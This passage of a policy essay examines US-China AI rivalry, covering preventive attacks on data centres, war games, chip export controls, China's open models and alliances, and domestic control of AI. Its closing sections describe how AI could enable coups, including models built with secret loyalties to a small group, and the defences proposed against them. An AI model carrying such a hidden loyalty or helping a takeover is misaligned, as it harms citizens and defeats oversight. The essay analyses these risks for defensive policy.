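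RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes growing concern in Washington that China may use force or coercion to take Taiwan. Mueller points out that even if a war over Taiwan began for reasons unrelated to AI, the United States or China might attack the other's data centres to weaken its economy or armed forces.

Attacking Taiwan's chip factories would hold back a rival's AI only slowly, because it would cut off new chips but leave those already in data centres running. If the United States was a few months from an intelligence explosion that mainly required better software, destroying the factories would probably come too late. It could do more to prevent a shift in power several years away, but a state with that much time also has more chance to catch up or negotiate. The stronger link between Taiwan and AI is therefore that rising tension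 over either could make leaders expect the worst about the other.

### Reasons to doubt an attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined the risk of a preventive attack in a 2025 working paper. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power to stop something as apparently harmless as training software. Burdette also co-wrote the article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* that year with Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak.

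Many leaders may also see superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think this complacency makes governments less careful about losing control of AI but also less likely to attack one another over it. This protection might not last, because they think a nuclear power would be much more likely to risk an attack if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

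Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily, because enemies adapt and wars between great powers are hard to win decisively. Leaders who accept this would have less reason to attack before a rival builds AGI. The wars in Ukraine and Iran support the argument as it applies to present AI, but they can offer only weak evidence about superintelligence.

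The early nuclear age offers the closest comparison. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in 1949. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, but the United States did not do so, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In both cases the United States let a rival gain a weapon that would greatly limit American freedom of action.

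Some weaker countries have been attacked to stop them from getting nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iraq then began a larger, secret programme, so the attack may have delayed one route to a bomb while encouraging another. This record suggests that an attack on a nuclear power's AI programme is unlikely, but that a non-nuclear state with an advanced AI programme would have less protection.

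Researchers have also used games to study the danger. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments, such as China and the United States, and other participants in the AI race. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying world-transforming AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

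RAND has designed a game called Breakwater specifically to study preventive attacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists three questions that it should help to answer:

- When might competitors use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival?
- How do beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take?
- What makes the competition more or less stable?

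RAND treats its findings from the first plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Such games can reveal routes to war that planners had missed, but they are a poor way to measure how likely those routes are. Players can order an attack without killing anyone, and the designers decide how strong AI becomes and how well sabotage works. Players who know the game is about an AI race may also be quicker to treat AI as a reason for war than a president with many other worries would be.

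### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In a RAND podcast interview, *AGI Rideout* (2026), they warn that governments become unpredictable when they treat AI as a contest with a single winner, because they are then acting on fears about the future.

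Rideout addresses the commitment problem directly. In the earlier example, a state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 60 to 40 percent in a year. If countermeasures kept that chance at 55 percent, the state would no longer do better by fighting. Protecting data centres instead makes an attack less useful. If an attacker had an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each of a company's four sites, it would disable all four only 41 percent of the time.

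Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". It adds better intelligence about rivals' AI, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for the promises to be enough on their own. The strategy also assumes superintelligence will emerge through many small, uneven steps. If it came in one large step, resilience might not keep a lagging state's prospects good enough to dissuade it from attacking, and the promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it was most needed.

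Resilience costs money before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Companies may also resist duplicating data centres or adding security that slows their research. But Jackson argues that preparing for accidents and disruption can be a competitive advantage. An attacker can still look for the weakest point, so protecting nine important facilities may achieve little if the tenth is an unprotected chip factory or power station that the others need.

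Some protective measures would also frighten the rival they were meant to deter. Moving AI research to secret underground sites would make the research harder to attack, but China would also find it harder to check that the United States was not close to superintelligence. MAIM has the opposite problem, because it reassures a rival by leaving AI projects open to attack. Mueller thinks some steps, such as keeping spare equipment and finding better ways to trace attacks, avoid this trade-off because they make a country safer without making it look more threatening. The United States would even benefit if China took some of the same steps, because China would have less reason to strike first if it expected to survive an American lead.

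## How alliances, semi-aligned states and export rules change who gains

No country makes advanced AI alone. American companies design the best chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using machines from several other countries. Many of the data centres that run those chips are in places that trade with both the United States and China. Who gains from AI therefore depends partly on who sells to whom and on what terms.

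### The case for a democratic lead

In October 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that democracies form an "entente" to get ahead in AI. They would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from authoritarian rivals. Their lead would deter those rivals, and they would share AI's benefits with countries that cooperated. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes these benefits as a sweetener to stop autocracies from competing.

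Amodei restated the plan in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would share chips freely, coordinate safety rules, help defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit other states that met its standards.

One reason for wanting democracies to lead in AI is military. Amodei thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War. The other reason is that AI could make repression easier. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he argues that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse, but AI might not. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance.

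The three-year gap in the military comparison does not yet exist. Chinese models lag by about a fifth of that on average. Amodei wants to widen the American lead. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes his claim that tighter controls could do so significantly over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most to geopolitics.

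### Whether the plan would provoke China

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, mainly because the winner could lose control of its AGI.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the value of a lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model becomes military domination, or why it would outweigh factories, energy and alliances. CNAS shares this doubt. It advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first, which would make little sense if being first were decisive.

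Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. In the RAND race game, a country gained 1.2 from haste when coming first was worth 10 and coming second was worth 4. If China expected the winners to use their lead to contain it, coming second might be worth only 1, and the gain from haste would rise to 1.8. A country that put the added danger of haste at 1.5 would then switch from caution to racing. Amodei's offer to share benefits could offset this, but Chinese leaders may not believe it, or may think it requires too many political concessions.

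China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese researchers noted that Amodei wants China to help slow AI while he tries to widen America's lead over China. One pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models. These are fair points, even though a state newspaper collected them. But they don't show that the entente has made China race harder, and China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before Amodei proposed the entente.

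### Four years of changing chip rules

The United States has already tried much of what Amodei recommends. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* trace the main changes.

| Date | China | United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Needs licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | No new limits |
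| October 2023 | Limits extend to weaker chips and to Chinese companies abroad | The UAE needs licences, India does not |
| January 2025 | Faces a near-total ban | A new rule caps each country's purchases |
| May 2025 | Ban on the best chips stays | Washington drops the cap, but the UAE still needs licences |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Can apply to buy Nvidia's H200 chip | No change |
| November 2026 | Can no longer freely rent large amounts of computing abroad | Data centres must check for Chinese customers |

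The cap came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three groups. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 close allies could buy unlimited chips, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Each remaining country had a basic allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's peak speed. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the allowance covered roughly 49,000 H100s per country. Governments that gave satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as many.

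The rule gave Washington something to trade for better security, but it also ranked India, Israel and Poland below countries such as Japan. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not issue a replacement for 18 months.

That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped such sales would slow China's drive to make its own chips. China also had leverage. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that China can restrict the rare earths used in American missiles and drones.

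### What the rules slowed and what got through

The controls have held back China's chip supply much more than its models. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cites an estimate by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

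Yet China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. This is partly because its companies could rent computing power that they could not buy. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that foreign data centres, most notably in Malaysia, supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing.

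Washington had reasons to tolerate this. Draudt-Véjares and Lee suggest that renting let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers and left the government able to threaten to cut off access. In November 2026 the government acted on that threat. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), providers now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s of computing from American chips, wherever the data centre is. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers.

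The rule could greatly limit China's computing power if Washington enforces it. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) cites forecasts that China would have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and add 1.3 million in 2027, with about half of that increase coming from rentals. Without the new rentals, China would end 2027 with about 2.35 million instead of 3 million. If it also lost its existing rentals, it would have just under 2 million, about a third less than forecast.

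Smuggling is harder to measure. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that sum would cover about 60,000 chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of smuggling to China, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed it was happening.

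Legal sales may have been the biggest gap. Reuters reports that the Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all were as powerful as an H100 and reached their buyers, they would provide more than twice the computing power of the offshore rentals. But many may never have arrived, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H200.

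### What the rules encouraged

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production and that scarcity probably pushed Chinese developers towards many of the efficient methods they have since published. After the November rule, Huawei said it would finish its next AI chip three quarters early, in the first quarter of 2027.

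Beijing has turned down American chips that its companies could have bought, which suggests that export controls are unlikely to be the only reason it wants independence. The controls still hurt Chinese developers. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* also reports that several of them now plan to release models once a year or less often, instead of every six months.

Whether export controls are worthwhile depends largely on how soon the gains from AI arrive. Suppose the controls halve China's computing power for five years but help it build a chip industry that no longer needs American technology after ten. They would serve the United States well if AI settles the balance of power within five years, as Amodei expects, but much less well if the gains come over decades, because Washington would lose its leverage before most of them arrived.

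### Free models and China's new organisation

China offers other countries a different arrangement. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). He also objected to the "overstretching" of national security and encouraged open-source development. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) adds that he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars.

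The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The organisation will train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers and support the United Nations' work on AI. Most members have little AI technology of their own, so they may adopt Chinese standards. Three members, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are among the five countries that Washington put under new chip licensing rules in November.

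Open-weight models make China's offer more attractive because nobody can switch off a model that a government has downloaded. American models lack this advantage. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable ones to become unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on them would have had to find a replacement immediately.

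Open models also suit Chinese companies that are short of chips, since customers run the models on their own computers. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), factories in China that use the models also produce data about how their machines work, which companies can use to improve industrial AI. Limits on the chips that train frontier models may do little to stop this.

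China's open release of AI models may not last. *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion article in The Blaze, mentions reports that Beijing is preparing to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, semi-aligned states that rely on free Chinese models could fall further behind the frontier, though they would keep the models they already have.

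### What a semi-aligned state can bargain for

A country that can buy AI from either the United States or China has some control over the conditions attached to the sale. Suppose American AI is worth 10 to it and Chinese AI is worth 7. It will accept American conditions, such as inspections, if they reduce the value of the American offer by less than 3. If the Chinese alternative improves to 9, it will accept only conditions that reduce the value by less than 1. An unreliable supplier also loses leverage. If there is a 20 percent chance that Washington will cut the country off and leave it with nothing, the American offer is worth only 8, and its conditions must reduce that value by less than 1 even when the Chinese alternative is worth 7.

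The UAE's choices fit this pattern. The country came under pressure to remove Huawei from its 5G network while negotiating to buy American F-35 fighters, and it suspended the talks in December 2021. Huawei's network equipment was good and cheap, so giving it up would have been expensive. But China had nothing comparable to Nvidia's best chips. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and sell its Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

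The UAE offers money, land and plentiful energy. In May 2025 it announced plans with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE still trades heavily with China, but it is not among the 37 members of China's AI organisation, although neighbouring Oman is.

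These safeguards mainly keep technology away from China and do less to control what the Emirati government does with it. Amodei warns that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres on their territory and use the AI running there. He considers this less dangerous than China's own AI industry, because a government that seized a data centre could run existing models but not build better ones.

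India has a larger domestic market and many more engineers, so it has more to bargain with. It also needed no American licence for AI chips, although for a few months the Diffusion Rule threatened to cap its purchases. American companies want to be there, and in October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion investment in an AI centre in Visakhapatnam. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain agreement, in February 2026.

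India gets electronic parts and open-weight models from China. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly border clash, but in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. This lets Indians use the models without sending their data to China. India chose this safeguard for itself, but local hosting does not prevent a user from retraining a model for hacking.

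India also buys oil and weapons from Russia, and in August 2025 Washington punished it for this with an extra 25 percent tariff. Such disputes are a reason not to depend on one supplier. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. But middle powers can do this only while they have access to frontier AI. CNAS therefore recommends that the United States offer alternatives to Chinese AI without unnecessarily constraining other countries' choices.

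### How competition can spread misuse

The same bargaining can weaken safeguards. A supplier with a worse product can win a contract by asking fewer questions about how the buyer will use it, and its rival may then drop its conditions. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, and NDTV reports that Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. NDTV's article does not show that either side weakened its safeguards, but a supplier that insisted on limits to police surveillance would risk losing the sale.

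In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32, so blocking Chinese sales alone would leave buyers with many other suppliers. Many of the buyers were democracies, and having the technology does not prove that a government abuses it.

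States could also give AI to armed groups that fight on their behalf. The United States gave Afghan fighters Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the 1980s and later spent millions of dollars trying to buy them back. A government could not recover a hacking model this way, because the group could keep a copy. So far, the public evidence that criminals and spies use widely available tools is stronger than the evidence that states supply groups with special models. Open-weight models reduce the need for a state sponsor, though a sponsor could still provide secret software flaws or lists of targets.

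### Who controls AI at home

Current Affairs, an American magazine, criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, but he ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI but never to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and said it had no interest in illegal surveillance. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Segal describes this as an apparent attempt to punish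 Anthropic and intimidate other companies.

The words "any lawful purpose" matter because AI can make legal surveillance far more powerful. Amodei notes that the government can buy Americans' data from private companies, and that recording conversations in public places would probably be constitutional. Officials could never listen to all the recordings themselves, but they could use AI to work out the political views of millions of people without breaking the law.

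There is also a good argument against letting a company decide. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a military may not want to depend on a supplier that can veto some of its operations. Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic's preferred regulations would give great power to a small elite. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law, but the historian Niall Ferguson writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that neither the race between companies nor the one between superpowers is meaningfully regulated. That leaves contracts to set the limits on military use, and a government can switch suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, though it said the agreement included similar limits.

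The greatest danger is that a small group could use AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later uses. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover.

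All three would reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so large coups succeed more often than this suggests, but needing fewer people is still an advantage. No army is close to replacing most of its soldiers with AI, but surveillance doesn't require that, so it could become a tool for seizing power much sooner.

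International competition makes these dangers harder to control. Fear of China can justify secrecy, and a secret national AI project would put the best models in the hands of a few officials and company managers. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. All three measures are harder to carry out when few people are allowed to know that a model exists.

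An alliance could help check a leader who seized power in one member country if the members shared the best AI models as well as chips, because the other members would then have equally good AI. But more copies of the models would also give China more chances to steal one. Amodei's proposed coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression, yet each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The other members could threaten to withhold chips from a small country that broke this rule, but they would have much less power over the United States.
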